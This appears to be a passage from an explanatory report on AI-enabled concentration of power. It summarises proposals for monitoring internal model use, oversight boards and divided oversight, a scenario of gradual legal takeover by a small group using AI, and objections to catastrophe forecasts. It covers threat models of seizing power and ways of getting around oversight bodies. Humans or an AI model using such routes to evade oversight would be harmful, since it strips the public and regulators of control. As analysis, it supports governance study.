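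Some of the most dangerous uses might never involve a customer. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that a company could accumulate power unnoticed by using its best models only internally. They recommend rules on which employees may use such a model and for what, a technical team to monitor that use, a board to approve it, and reports to selected government agencies. For a government-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to block new training runs. Such a board would do little against a president who could dismiss its members. She also proposes a protected way for staff to object and advance planning for an internal power grab.

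A leader bent on taking power would try to remove any of these measures. Davidson and colleagues answer that many leaders are opportunists who would not plot for years but might seize power if the means were already available. Leaders could also use fear of a coup as an excuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter suggested that they might "mitigate" the risk by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. The commenter did not endorse this cynical view, but it is a practical reason to divide oversight among several bodies that different parties control. With a single overseer, the president and the companies come closer to being one actor, and the correlation in the table rises.

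### Power without a coup

Hadshar's larger worry is that a small group could gain control without a coup. In a scenario she described to Qureshi, the United States still holds elections, but parties use AI from the big technology companies to choose candidates, so they pick people those companies like. Most people have no job, and candidates compete over the size of state payments. Voters become richer and mostly contented, while a few owners and officials decide foreign policy and investment among themselves. This is close to the coalition model, with the public outside the coalition.

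*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not enough to show that a catastrophe, or even a permanent loss of control by the public, will follow. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. It also says that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe. Hadshar's explanation starts with the loss of bargaining power that Drago and Laine describe. She adds that people would depend on AI to understand what was happening, so they might not notice in time. She accepts that nearly everyone would have a reason to resist such an outcome, because they would lose from it, and that AI might help large groups organise.

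Her scenario is harder to test than a coup because it has no decisive day. Several of the safeguards above would also do little against it. Every step is legal, so a model that follows the law would assist with all of them, and an auditor would find no hidden loyalty in an AI system that openly serves its owner. Shared access and competition would still help, as would journalists and courts that don't rely on the companies' own AI for information.
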